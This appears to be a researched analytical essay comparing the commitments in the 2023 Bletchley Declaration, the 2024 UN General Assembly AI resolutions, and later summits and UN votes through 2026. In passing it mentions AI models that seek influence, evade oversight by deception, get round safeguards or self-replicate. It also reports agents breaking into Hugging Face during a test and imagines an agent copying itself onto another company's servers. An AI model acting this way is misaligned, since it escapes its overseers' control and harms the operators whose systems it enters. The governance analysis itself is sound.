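Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced the Bletchley summit in June 2023 after visiting President Biden in Washington, according to UKTN (2023), a British technology news site. The UK government wrote in its introduction for participants, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), that the meeting would focus on misuse and loss of control. It left misinformation, bias and mass automation to existing international bodies and each country's own policies.

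Britain also kept the guest list short. Besides the host, 27 governments are on the UK government's list of confirmed attendees. By early September, Britain had invited only six of the EU's 27 members, UKTN reported, citing the news site Sifted. Russia is not on the list, and neither is South Africa, which UKTN had expected to take part. Alibaba, Tencent and the Chinese Academy of Sciences are on it, as are several dozen universities and campaign groups. Other civil society groups complained that Britain had shut them out, according to Fortune (2023).

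Twenty-eight countries and the European Union joined the Declaration on 1 November 2023. By group, the countries are:

- G7: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States
- Rest of Europe: Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland and Ukraine
- Asia and the Pacific: Australia, China, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea
- Middle East: Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates
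- Africa: Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda
- Latin America: Brazil and Chile

New Zealand was on the attendee list but did not join the Declaration until 23 October 2024. More than 160 UN members remain outside it, including nearly all African states.

### The argument over China

Britain invited China to the summit during a spying row. Police had arrested a parliamentary researcher under the Official Secrets Act, according to LBC's *China invited to Sunak's AI summit despite Westminster spy row* (2023). Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, asked him to withdraw the invitation. The Independent quotes her as saying that "no reasonable person" would expect China to abide by anything agreed there. Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, told the Daily Mail that engaging with China only made Britain look weak. James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, replied that Britain could not protect its public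 from AI risks if it excluded one of the leading AI nations, according to HuffPost UK.

Two days before the summit, the London think tank Chatham House noted in *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) that China had accepted its invitation but could still pull out because Washington had just tightened its export controls on advanced AI chips. A day after the new controls, Xi Jinping had launched his Global AI Governance Initiative, which opposed barriers and "unilateral coercive measures" (Chatham House's words).

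Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, spoke at the opening session of the Bletchley summit, and his delegation called for more representation of developing countries in AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023).

Accounts of the second day are less clear. Sunak chaired a smaller meeting of what Britain called like-minded representatives, and the first reports, including one by Sandle, Coulter and colleagues for Reuters, said that China took no part in that day's talks. A day later China's science ministry said Wu had been in the meeting, although Britain had not listed him and he was not in the group photograph. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* gives several possible reasons for the omission, including protocol, since Wu was junior to the others. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, had said that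 some sessions were for like-minded countries and might not be appropriate for China. Sunak was satisfied with the result. He said that the people who had told him not to invite China and those who had told him he would never get an agreement with it "were wrong".

### What changed between the draft and the final text

Officials did most of the negotiating before the summit. Britain circulated a draft dated 16 October and hoped to settle the wording by 25 October. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) quotes enough of that draft to compare it with the published text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023).

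The largest change concerns loss of control. The draft attributed the most significant frontier risks to misuse or to problems of control, in which AI systems might "seek to increase their own influence" and leave people with less control over them. The final text says that substantial risks "may arise" from misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", where alignment means getting a model to pursue what people want from it. The negotiators dropped the claim that these were the most significant frontier risks, and they described control problems as unintended faults instead of as AI systems seeking influence.

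They also removed the word "dangerous", which occurs four times in the quoted parts of the draft and nowhere in the final text. For example, "the most dangerous capabilities" became "the most significant capabilities". In a separate change, "clear evaluation metrics" became "appropriate evaluation metrics". Britain's press release, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), still refers to "potentially dangerous frontier AI capabilities", which looks like a leftover from the draft.

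Not every change weakened the text. The draft's warning of "significant, even catastrophic, harm" became "serious, even catastrophic, harm" in the final version. The governments kept "catastrophic" even though they took out "dangerous".

The comparison does not show who asked for which change. The objection that softened the passage on control could equally have come from China, India, France or an American lawyer. By 2026, China's own Framework 3.0 warned of models acquiring permissions and outside resources without authorisation, which is closer to the British draft than to the text everyone accepted in 2023.

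### What the signatories recognise

The signatories accept that frontier AI's capabilities are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict. They say they are especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about frontier models amplifying disinformation. They also accept that many of the risks are inherently international and that countries can best deal with them together.

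The Declaration covers much more than frontier AI, although Britain had tried to limit the summit to that subject. It lists issues including human rights, fairness, bias, privacy and data protection, and calls all of them "critically important". Fortune described the list as "broad strokes" but credited the governments with acknowledging what worries many people about AI now. The Declaration also welcomes policies that could help developing countries build AI capacity.

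As a result, governments with quite different fears could sign the same document. States worried about deepfakes, engineered viruses or being left behind could all find their concerns in it, without having to rank them. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) acknowledges that participants had "a range of views as to which risks should be prioritised". States coordinated at Bletchley by leaving these differences unresolved. That works for a shared statement, but a common test has to measure something in particular, so the states designing one would have to choose which risks to test for.

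Even the definition of frontier AI is ambiguous. It covers general-purpose models, and some specialised ones, that match or exceed "today's most advanced models". If "today" means November 2023, a great many models now qualify, including some that people can run on their own computers. If it means the day the text is read, the set of models keeps changing. Nobody has had to settle which reading is correct, because no duty depends on the definition.

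### What they resolve to do, and what they only encourage

The signatories "resolve" to do four things: work together towards AI that is safe and serves everyone, intensify and sustain their cooperation on frontier risks, support an international network of research on frontier safety, and keep up a global dialogue while continuing that research. They also set an agenda of building a shared scientific understanding of the risks and "respective risk-based policies across our countries". The word "respective" means that each country writes its own policy.

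Two other phrases make these promises easier to keep. "As appropriate" or "where appropriate" occurs five times, most importantly in the resolution on frontier risks, where states will cooperate to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". They commit to identifying and understanding the risks without that condition, but each government decides for itself whether acting is appropriate. The signatories also refer twice to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", once when they discuss how countries might classify risks and once when they accept that their approaches may differ. This wording allowed the EU, the United States and China to comply without changing course. The EU could carry on with its proposed AI Act, the United States could rely on voluntary measures and an executive order, and China could keep its rules on what chatbots may tell the public.

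| Subject | Operative words | What a state has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic harm | "There is potential for" | Nothing; this is a shared belief |
| Bias, privacy, human rights | "affirm the necessity and urgency of addressing them" | Address them somehow, by no set date |
| Frontier risks | "resolve to intensify and sustain our cooperation" | Keep cooperating, and decide for itself whether to act |
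| Common principles and codes | "note the relevance of" | Nothing |
| National safety policies | "our agenda … will focus on" | Develop a policy of its own design |
| Research network | "resolve to support" | Give support of some kind, in any amount |
| Help for developing countries | "welcome" | Nothing |
| Openness by developers | "encourage" | Nothing, and developers may decline |
| Next meeting | "look forward to" | Expect to meet in 2024 |

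The signatories use their firmest language about companies, stating that developers of unusually powerful and potentially harmful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing. They encourage these developers to provide "context-appropriate transparency and accountability" about their plans to measure and reduce harmful capabilities, but no government promises to require it.

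The Declaration uses "must" only once, to state that safety must be considered throughout an AI system's life, without assigning that task to any particular person or state. It sets no budget, reporting requirement, complaints procedure or limit on what anyone may build, and it omits military uses of AI. Truss's objection that China would not keep its word therefore largely misses the point, because it is hard to name anything China could have done, short of abandoning all cooperation, that would clearly have broken the agreement.

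A week after the summit, British ministers told Parliament in the *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that 28 governments had signed the Declaration and that it "committed countries" to further collaboration on the science. The published text has no signatures, only a list of "the countries represented", and does not use the word "commit". The missing signatures make no legal difference because the Declaration is non-binding, but a reader who knew only the ministers' statement would think that states had promised more than they had.

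### The testing statement of 2 November

On the second day Sunak announced what he called a landmark agreement to test new AI models before their release. The document behind it, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is the chair's account of what participants recognised and planned. It lists the EU and ten countries: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It does not list 18 countries that had joined the Declaration the day before, including China and India. Three of the 18 (Ireland, the Netherlands and Spain) took part only through the EU. The statement also names ten companies (counting Google and Google DeepMind separately), none of them Chinese.

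The subject is much more specific than anything in the Declaration. Governments recognise a growing role in making sure that outsiders evaluate frontier models developed in their countries, before and after deployment, for harm to national security, public safety and society. They intend to share results with other countries where a model will be used, if they can do so "safely, securely and appropriately". They also want to work towards common testing methods and, eventually, common standards. On the four levels of coordination, this goes beyond shared statements to the exchange of information and the beginnings of common tests.

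The verbs are hardly firmer, though. Governments "plan, depending on their circumstances," to invest in testing, and they "will plan to collaborate" with one another, which taken literally commits them only to making a plan. The smaller group stated its aims more precisely but was almost as free not to act on them.

Bletchley only partly supports the idea that fewer states will make a promise if it is more specific. The exception is a third document from the summit, *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). All 28 countries, including China and India, backed it on 2 November, along with the EU and Mexico. The undertaking was fairly specific. Britain had already commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair the report and would provide the secretariat, the participating countries would have representatives on an advisory panel, and publication was due before the next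 summit.

However, the report required much less of governments than testing did. It was to summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations, so no state had to open its companies' models or receive advice on what to do about them. Testing for dangerous capabilities shows what a model can do in a cyberattack, and sharing the results gives others that information. The group seems to have shrunk when cooperation involved the models themselves, and the level of detail in the promise probably mattered less.

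The narrowing is also limited as evidence because Britain chose whom to invite. Reuters reports that China did not agree to the testing proposal and that its science ministry declined to say why, which suggests that someone had asked China to agree. But Sandle and colleagues report that when a journalist asked Sunak why he had not invited China to discuss testing, he defended inviting it to only some parts of the summit. China may have refused, or Britain may never have made a serious offer. India's absence is even harder to interpret because the British statement gives no reason for it.

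Most of the missing countries had no frontier developer and so had little to offer for testing, but this can't fully explain their absence, because Australia and Singapore had none either and were on the list. The ten countries listed were the United States and its allies or close partners, and the statement refers to collaborating with governments that have "aligned interests". When South Korea and Britain held the next summit in Seoul, they again invited China only to the ministerial meeting, according to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*.

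Participants discussed limits on development, but no group of any size agreed to them. The Chair's Summary lists eight "more ambitious policies" for later meetings. One was that governments might presume some models dangerous until their developers had proved them safe, with certain levels of capability acting as gates. Another was that governments should test models early in training. Several participants thought that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis. The summary does not attribute these suggestions to particular governments or companies, and its wording, such as "it was suggested", does not commit anyone to them.

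### Two readings of the Declaration

In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (2023), Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher at Cambridge, called the Declaration an important step that showed international consensus on the potential for catastrophic harm. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) similarly describes agreement among countries "across the ideological spectrum". It reports that the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, called for global solutions even among vigorous competitors. She shared the stage with Wu, who wanted collaboration against the unintended harms of frontier models.

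The timing supports this view. China signed within weeks of new American controls on the chips its companies needed, and the United States signed alongside the country it was trying to hold back. Either could have stayed away with little consequence. The word "catastrophic" also made it harder for any signatory to claim later that campaigners or rivals had invented the danger.

Others thought the wording was loose enough for everyone to sign and carry on as before. Darren Jones, a Labour MP, had predicted in UKTN that the summit might identify risks but would probably not produce firm agreements on how to address them. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* questioned the strength of what had been agreed, partly because Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences was still calling for a network of national safety institutes after the Declaration was published.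 That is weak evidence, since a scientist can support the Declaration and still want further measures.

New Zealand's accession is better evidence for the sceptics, because it shows what joining required of a government new to the text. In the New Zealand government's *NZ Joins UK Initiative For AI Safety*, the responsible minister, Judith Collins, announced no new law, testing body or duty on developers. She cited work already under way and a planned consultation on a strategy "to encourage greater use of AI". New Zealand has no frontier developer to regulate, so this doesn't prove that joining was equally easy for the United States or China, although they agreed to the same words.

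The two readings are compatible, because a government can sincerely believe that AI might cause a catastrophe and still prefer a text that does not bind it. The Declaration proves that 28 governments were willing to say jointly and publicly that such harm is possible. It is also good evidence of what they would not put in writing, at least in that forum and on that timetable. It cannot show what they privately believed, or whether any of them later acted differently because of it.

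The Declaration also does not show that its signatories saw the danger alike. A government that puts the chance of catastrophic harm at 1% can agree that "there is potential for" it, and so can one that puts the chance at 25%. In the earlier worked example, the first always races and the second is always cautious, yet both could have signed at Bletchley without saying anything false.

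## What the 2024 UN General Assembly resolutions commit states to

Britain chose which governments came to Bletchley, where 28 countries joined the Declaration, but all 193 UN member states have a vote in the General Assembly. The Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024. The United States led resolution 78/265 of 21 March, and China led resolution 78/311 of 1 July.

### Legal force, and adoption without a vote

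Under the UN Charter, the Assembly can make recommendations to states but cannot legislate for them. Its binding powers mainly cover the UN's own affairs, such as the budget, and it can assign work to the Secretary-General. ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* describes both AI resolutions as non-binding, like the Bletchley Declaration.

In a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said that a General Assembly resolution can sometimes be evidence of an existing or emerging legal rule, depending on its content and how members adopted it. Kamala Harris, then US vice president, called resolution 78/265 a historic step towards "clear international norms". Mishra's report for the UN's news service, *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, described it as the Assembly's first resolution on regulating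 AI. By contrast, *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024), an account in a legal journal, describes a set of goals and principles that creates no rules, starts no work on a treaty and proposes no form of international governance.

The official transcript, the UN General Assembly's *63rd plenary meeting* (2024), shows that adopting the resolution required little of members. The Assembly's president, Dennis Francis, asked whether he could take it that members wished to adopt the draft, and it passed because nobody objected. The US ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, said afterwards that all 193 members had "spoken in one voice", but the procedure did not distinguish governments that supported the text from those that had doubts or had not read it. At the same meeting, the Assembly used the same procedure to declare an international year of peace and trust and an international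 day against organised crime.

A delegation with reservations can let a text pass and then explain how it interprets the wording. Mexico's delegate tried to do this for resolution 78/265, but Francis ruled that she was too late because he had closed the item. She replied that Mexico had asked in time. The transcript includes her complaint about procedure but not Mexico's view of the resolution.

Silence still provides weak evidence of acceptance, because any member can ask for a vote. In August 2025, for example, the Assembly voted 158 to 2, with one abstention, on a text about the Sevilla Commitment, a plan for financing development (Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, *UN General Assembly, 79th session*, 2025). A government that strongly opposed resolution 78/265 could have forced a vote too.

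Sponsorship is better evidence of support, since a government has to put its name to the text. The draft of 11 March 2024 had 55 sponsors, including the United States. Just before the adoption, an official read out 68 more names, including China and India, which brought the total to 123. By then the sponsors included every Bletchley country except Rwanda, but not Russia or Mexico.

China's sponsorship of the American text is therefore on the official record. Accounts of the July adoption are less clear about whether the United States sponsored China's text. ABC News reports that the text had over 140 sponsors and American support, and *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* also mentions American support, but neither lists the United States as a sponsor. "Support" could mean sponsorship or only a decision not to ask for a vote. Fu Cong, China's ambassador, thanked the United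 States for its positive role in the process.

### What resolution 78/265 covers

The UN General Assembly resolution *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) applies only to AI "in the non-military domain". This limit is hard to apply to frontier models, because an army and a hospital can use the same one. The Assembly does not explain whether such a model falls outside the resolution entirely or only when soldiers use it. The resolution seems to cover civilian police and companies that develop AI for the public.

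The United States was addressing military AI separately, through a non-binding declaration on responsible military use that it had drafted and 54 countries had endorsed. Thomas-Greenfield hoped the negotiations on 78/265 would serve as a model for talks on military AI. Leaving military AI out of the resolution made agreement easier, but it also excluded the uses of AI that rival governments have most reason to fear from each other.

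The resolution's title ends with "for sustainable development", and the Assembly judges AI largely by its effect on the 17 Sustainable Development Goals for 2030, which range from ending poverty to protecting the climate. The Assembly resolves in the second operative paragraph to promote safe, secure and trustworthy AI and so speed up progress towards these goals. It adds that the standard of safe, secure and trustworthy AI should "promote, not hinder" digital transformation and equitable access. A safety rule that delayed a useful system would be hard to reconcile with that sentence, although a government could reply that an unsafe system does not help development either.

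The Assembly gives its reasons in a resolution's preamble and acts in the numbered operative paragraphs. Each operative paragraph opens with a verb that indicates how much the Assembly is asking. Only the first two of the 13 open with "resolves". In the first, members resolve to bridge the digital divides between and within countries, but they set no date and name no sum of money.

The Assembly "calls upon" states to help developing countries with skills, infrastructure, funding and technology. This is a request, but conventionally a firmer one than "encourages", the verb the Assembly uses for most of the measures for making AI safe. It also attaches conditions to those measures: "where appropriate" and in line with "national priorities and circumstances". These conditions closely resemble the ones at Bletchley and have the same effect.

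Even in its firmer request for help, the Assembly asks for technology transfer only "on mutually agreed terms". Before the adoption, Thomas-Greenfield told members that the United States took this to mean voluntary transfer. Developing countries gained an official statement of their needs, but no claim to any particular chip, model or funding.

### Systems that cannot comply with human rights law

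The fifth paragraph comes closest to a prohibition. In it, the UN General Assembly calls on all member states to "refrain from or cease the use of" AI systems that nobody could run without breaking international human rights law, and of those that create "undue risks" for people's human rights. This request has no exception for national circumstances. ARTICLE 19's *UN: AI resolution must prioritise human rights and sustainable development*, a joint statement by civil society groups, strongly commends this wording.

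Few systems would be impossible to operate lawfully. Police can use face-recognition cameras to find a missing child or to follow dissidents, and because the first use may be lawful, that part of the clause probably wouldn't cover the cameras. The words "undue risks" could still apply to them. But the Assembly does not define an undue risk or appoint anyone to identify one, so in practice the government that owns the cameras decides whether they pose one.

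Human rights law also binds states whether or not the Assembly mentions it, so the clause mainly adds political pressure. Campaigners can quote it to a government that accepted it. China sponsored the resolution even though its generative AI rules ban political content that human rights law would often protect. The Chinese government evidently did not think the clause required it to change those rules.

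The clause could in principle apply to frontier AI. A lawyer might argue that a model able to help someone make a biological weapon poses an undue risk to the right to life. But the request concerns only the use of AI, which the preamble lists as a separate stage from development, testing and deployment. Read literally, the clause would not prevent a company from training such a model or cover a test like the one during which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

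### Testing before deployment

The sixth paragraph contains 17 suggestions for promoting safe AI. One is "encouraging effective measures" to identify, evaluate, test for, prevent and reduce risks during design and development, and before deployment. The measures should promote innovation and be "internationally interoperable", which roughly means able to work together across borders.

The Assembly thus encourages governments to encourage measures. It does not say who should carry out the tests, which dangers they should look for, what result would count as a failure or what should happen to a model that fails. A government could meet the request by publishing voluntary guidance or by requiring developers to have outsiders test their models, so checking compliance could hardly distinguish a cautious state from a careless one.

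The paragraph brought the idea of early testing to many more governments. China and India, which were absent from the testing statement at Bletchley, both sponsored the resolution less than five months later. But the paragraph leaves out that statement's provisions for outside evaluation and sharing results, so China's sponsorship is poor evidence that it would accept the Bletchley arrangement.

Two other suggestions are relevant to frontier AI. The Assembly encourages ways for users and third parties to report vulnerabilities, misuse and incidents. These would resemble an incident channel between governments, but the reports need not go to another government. The Assembly also encourages those who build and run AI, "including advanced artificial intelligence systems", to share more information on mutually agreed terms. "Advanced" is the resolution's closest term to "frontier", but the Assembly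 does not define it or call for extra precautions with advanced systems.

### What is missing from the text

Resolution 78/265 does not use the words "frontier" or "catastrophic", and it does not mention loss of control, in those or similar words. It also does not mention biotechnology or cyberattacks, the two areas that especially concerned the governments at Bletchley.

The preamble lists risks including slower progress towards the development goals, wider digital divides, bias, discrimination, less reliable information and violations of privacy. The list ends with "accidents" and threats from malicious actors, the closest equivalents to loss of control and misuse. The Assembly attributes all these risks to the "improper or malicious" design, development, deployment and use of AI. That description would cover a model that escaped from a reckless developer, but it is less clear whether it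 would cover one that escaped from a careful developer.

The Assembly also encourages human oversight, such as reviewing automated decisions, offering a decision by a person instead, and providing redress to those harmed. These measures would help someone whom a computer had wrongly refused a loan. People who fear loss of control worry about cases such as an agent copying itself to another company's servers, where these measures would not help the operator.

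The American government had graver dangers in mind at the time. In her statement on the day of the adoption, Harris described a spectrum of risk that began with "catastrophic risks to all of humanity". Thomas-Greenfield told the Assembly that AI "poses existential, universal challenges", a phrase repeated in the UN press release, *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*. But her examples were deepfakes during elections, biased algorithms and disruption to jobs. She also named the Bletchley Declaration as one of the initiatives the resolution built on, so her delegation knew that stronger wording was available.

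### China's resolution on capacity-building

The July resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2024), also excludes military AI. Members resolve to bridge digital divides and to cooperate on building capacity in developing countries. They encourage richer states, and developing countries able to help, to provide training, technical assistance, joint laboratories and technology, again on mutually agreed terms.

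Little of the text concerns risk. The Assembly recognises that improper or malicious AI "could pose potential risks and challenges", but gives no list comparable to the one in its March resolution. Elsewhere it mentions discrimination, algorithmic bias and the potential risks of open-source models. The words "frontier" and "catastrophic" do not appear, and the text does not mention loss of control or call for models to be tested before deployment.

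Some passages have more to do with the rivalry between the two sponsors. In July, the UN General Assembly called for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. The March resolution had used nearly the same phrase, but only recognised a need to collaborate on providing such an environment. After the July adoption, Fu used the phrase to criticise a US Treasury rule, proposed ten days earlier, that would restrict American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. He said the rule did not foster an inclusive environment. The United States had accepted the wording but not Fu's reading of it, and a non-binding resolution gives nobody the authority to settle the disagreement.

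China did not get everything it wanted either. Fu said Beijing wanted to highlight the UN's central role in governing AI, but in the resolution members support a central role for the UN in "international development cooperation". That is much narrower, and the United States could accept it without agreeing to a global regulator.

The clearest instruction in either resolution is in the final paragraph, where the General Assembly asks the Secretary-General to report, during the session beginning in September 2025, on the challenges that developing countries face in building AI capacity. The request comes with no new money. Neither resolution gives anyone a comparable task on the safety of AI models, or requires states to report on what they have done.

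### How the resolutions compare with Bletchley

| | Bletchley Declaration | Resolution 78/265 | Resolution 78/311 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | 28 countries and the EU, invited by Britain | 193 UN members; 123 sponsors | 193 UN members; over 140 sponsors |
| Risks named | Catastrophic harm, misuse, problems of control, bias, loss of privacy | Setbacks to development, digital divides, bias, loss of privacy, accidents, malicious actors | Digital divides, bias, unspecified "potential risks" |
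| Duties on states | None binding; cooperate on frontier risks | None binding; stop using systems that violate human rights, encourage testing, help poorer countries | None binding; help poorer countries build capacity |
| Follow-up | Another summit in 2024; support for a research network | Further discussion; work by UN agencies | A report by the Secretary-General |
| Military use | Not mentioned | Excluded | Excluded |

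The larger the group, the less attention it gave to catastrophic risk. The small group behind the testing statement focused on dangerous capabilities and national security. The wider group behind the Declaration kept the word "catastrophic" but listed it among many other concerns. The Assembly focused mainly on development and left catastrophic risk out. The duties did not become any firmer, since the promises of help are as loose as those of safety.

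This pattern may arise because few UN members can do much about the safety of frontier models, but almost all of them can benefit from training, computing power and better internet connections. A sponsor who wants everyone's agreement will therefore emphasise development, whereas an invited group can concentrate on a danger that matters most to the countries able to cause or prevent it.

### Did the texts simply have different purposes?

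The resolutions may instead differ from the Bletchley Declaration because the governments were writing about different subjects. The declaration came out of a summit that Britain called on frontier safety, whereas the American and Chinese drafts both went to the Assembly under an agenda item on economic and social goals. A week before the March adoption, the United States and 54 co-sponsors said in their *Joint Statement on the Proposed UNGA Resolution on Artificial Intelligence Systems*, published by the EU's diplomatic service, that AI's benefits had to reach countries at all levels of development. A text with that aim would naturally read differently from a declaration on frontier safety.

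Resolution 78/311, adopted in July, is about capacity-building, which is probably enough to explain why it contains nothing about uncontrollable models. The difference in purpose also explains why the March resolution contains more about safety, since the General Assembly had the same members both times.

This explanation works less well for resolution 78/265, whose sponsors put "safe, secure and trustworthy" in the title and devoted the longest paragraph to measures for achieving it. Mentioning catastrophic risk would have been natural there. The sponsors also chose the resolution's purpose themselves. Thomas-Greenfield said that her delegation had consulted more than 120 countries over several months, and that "leaving no one behind" had guided both the text and its drafting. If the United States framed safety as a development issue because it wanted a universal text, the membership helped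 determine the purpose, and the two explanations overlap.

The list of sponsors is further, though inconclusive, evidence of this. The 27 Bletchley countries that sponsored 78/265 had accepted the word "catastrophic" less than five months earlier, so they could presumably have accepted it again. Either some of the other UN members resisted it or nobody thought it worth proposing. The Assembly adopted the draft of 11 March, which already lacked the word, so any argument about it took place earlier, in informal talks.

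Bletchley is a better test because the purpose there stayed the same. The Declaration included bias and disinformation, although Britain had tried to keep such subjects out, while the smaller group's statement dealt mostly with testing. This suggests that a wider membership broadens a text even when the host wants to keep it narrow. But Britain chose who joined which discussion, so the size of the group may not be the only reason the texts differed.

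The UN General Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons shows that a body with a large membership can still focus on grave dangers. The Assembly adopted *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, resolution 78/241, in December 2023, three months before the American text on civilian AI. CADE's *UN General Assembly adopts resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* reports that members expressed concern about the effect of such weapons on global security. A United Nations summary of the earlier committee debate adds that the concerns included an arms race and the spread of these weapons to armed groups.

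But members voted on that resolution in committee, whereas they adopted both texts on civilian AI without a vote. The number of states may therefore matter less than the need to avoid an objection from any of them. Supporters can keep a contested warning in a text that goes to a vote and accept some opposition, but when they need consensus, a single determined government can make them choose between the warning and the consensus. The claim that wider membership pushes a text towards development is strongest for texts meant to be adopted by consensus, and three documents and one counterexample cannot establish it as a general rule.

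## What states signed and how they voted from 2024 to 2026

The General Assembly adopted both of its 2024 resolutions on AI without a vote, so the record does not show how many governments had doubts. Signatures and recorded votes are better data because each government has to take a public position or visibly avoid one. Between May 2024 and November 2026, states signed texts at three more AI summits and twice cast recorded votes at the UN about a new scientific panel on AI.

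### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

South Korea and Britain hosted the first follow-up to Bletchley in May 2024. Companies made their own commitments there, and governments issued two main texts. On 21 May the leaders of ten countries and the European Union endorsed the Seoul Declaration. The same governments had backed the testing statement at Bletchley. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU endorsed a longer Seoul Ministerial Statement. Brazil, China and Ireland had joined the Bletchley Declaration but did not endorse this statement, while Mexico and New Zealand were new.

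The ministers were more specific about loss of control than the governments at Bletchley had been. They recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it was able or inclined to evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people, getting round its safeguards or copying itself without permission. They also named help with chemical or biological weapons as a risk. They hoped to develop proposals before the next summit on thresholds, the points at which a model's risks would be severe unless someone reduced them.

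India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and Saudi Arabia all accepted this wording, although none of them builds frontier models. This weakens the idea that countries outside the AI industry will sign only texts about development. To sign a text on safety, they may need an invitation to a meeting on the subject and a host who includes it in the draft.

China sent a delegation to the ministerial meeting but did not endorse the statement. It may have objected to the wording, or to a format that again kept it out of the leaders' session. The missing endorsement does not show that it rejected the warning about loss of control, which China's own standards body made in similar terms two years later.

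France shifted the focus away from safety when it hosted the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The closing statement, on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, dealt mainly with access, jobs, energy use, market concentration and AI in the public interest. On safety, it praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments from them. It set no thresholds and did not repeat Seoul's passage on models that evade oversight. About 60 parties signed, including China, India, the EU and the African Union Commission. Published totals vary slightly, partly because some governments joined late.

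The United States and Britain both refused to sign the Paris summit statement, but for nearly opposite reasons, which a count of signatures would not show. JD Vance, the American vice president, told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and he warned other countries against partnerships with authoritarian governments. The British government said the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Britain did sign separate Paris texts on sustainability and cybersecurity.

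India hosted the fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. When India published the New Delhi Declaration on 21 February, 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed it, and a few more followed. The United States, Britain and China all endorsed it. The Declaration covers access to computing power, skills, science, economic growth and trustworthy AI, and its initiatives are voluntary. It contains very little on severe risks from frontier models.

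The day before India published the New Delhi Declaration, Michael Kratsios repeated at the summit that Washington rejected global AI governance. The United States evidently saw no conflict between that position and joining the Declaration. Britain also joined, although the text addressed its complaint about national security no better than the Paris text had.

Endorsements rose from 28 in Seoul to about 60 in Paris and 88 in New Delhi, while attention to catastrophic risk fell. The earlier texts showed the same pattern, but France and India chose broader themes before anyone signed, so those themes may have attracted the extra signatories.

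### From the Global Digital Compact to a scientific panel

The UN process began with the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital policy that the General Assembly adopted in September 2024 as an annex to its Pact for the Future. Member states agreed in the compact to set up a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance, and left the details for later.

On the day the Assembly adopted the Pact, Russia proposed adding a paragraph against UN interference in matters within a state's domestic jurisdiction. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African states, moved that the Assembly not consider the amendment. The motion passed by 143 votes to seven, with 15 abstentions, and the Assembly then adopted the Pact and the Compact without a vote. Belarus, North Korea and Nicaragua were among the six countries that voted with Russia. In November 2026 all three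 co-sponsored Russia's draft in support of the panel and the dialogue.

Negotiations on the details ran from January to August 2025. According to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, the 24 June draft added wording that explicitly limited it to the non-military domain, as the 2024 resolutions were.

Successive drafts also scaled back what the dialogue was meant to produce. In the third revision, it would lead to a General Assembly resolution on AI governance, which proved contentious. The fourth revision replaced this with negotiations on a declaration "reflecting common understandings on priority areas". CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* reports that, in the final text, the dialogue's results only feed into a later review of the Compact and further discussions. Members also promised no new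 money, since the Secretary-General was to support both bodies within existing resources.

The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote on 26 August 2025. It provides for a panel of 40 experts to assess the risks, opportunities and effects of AI, mainly by reviewing existing research. The EU welcomed the consensus. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China (the main bloc of developing countries), said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but still wanted robust capacity-building. Both statements appear in the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

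The United States let the text pass in August, although it was willing to object alone. At the same meeting, it cast the only vote against a resolution on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. Six months later the same government changed course, so its silence in August was poor evidence of support.

### The vote on the panel's members

In February 2026 the Secretary-General, António Guterres, submitted a list of 40 experts for the Assembly to appoint. The United States asked for a recorded vote, and the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 members have no recorded vote, so the result shows the positions of fewer than two-thirds of the UN's members.

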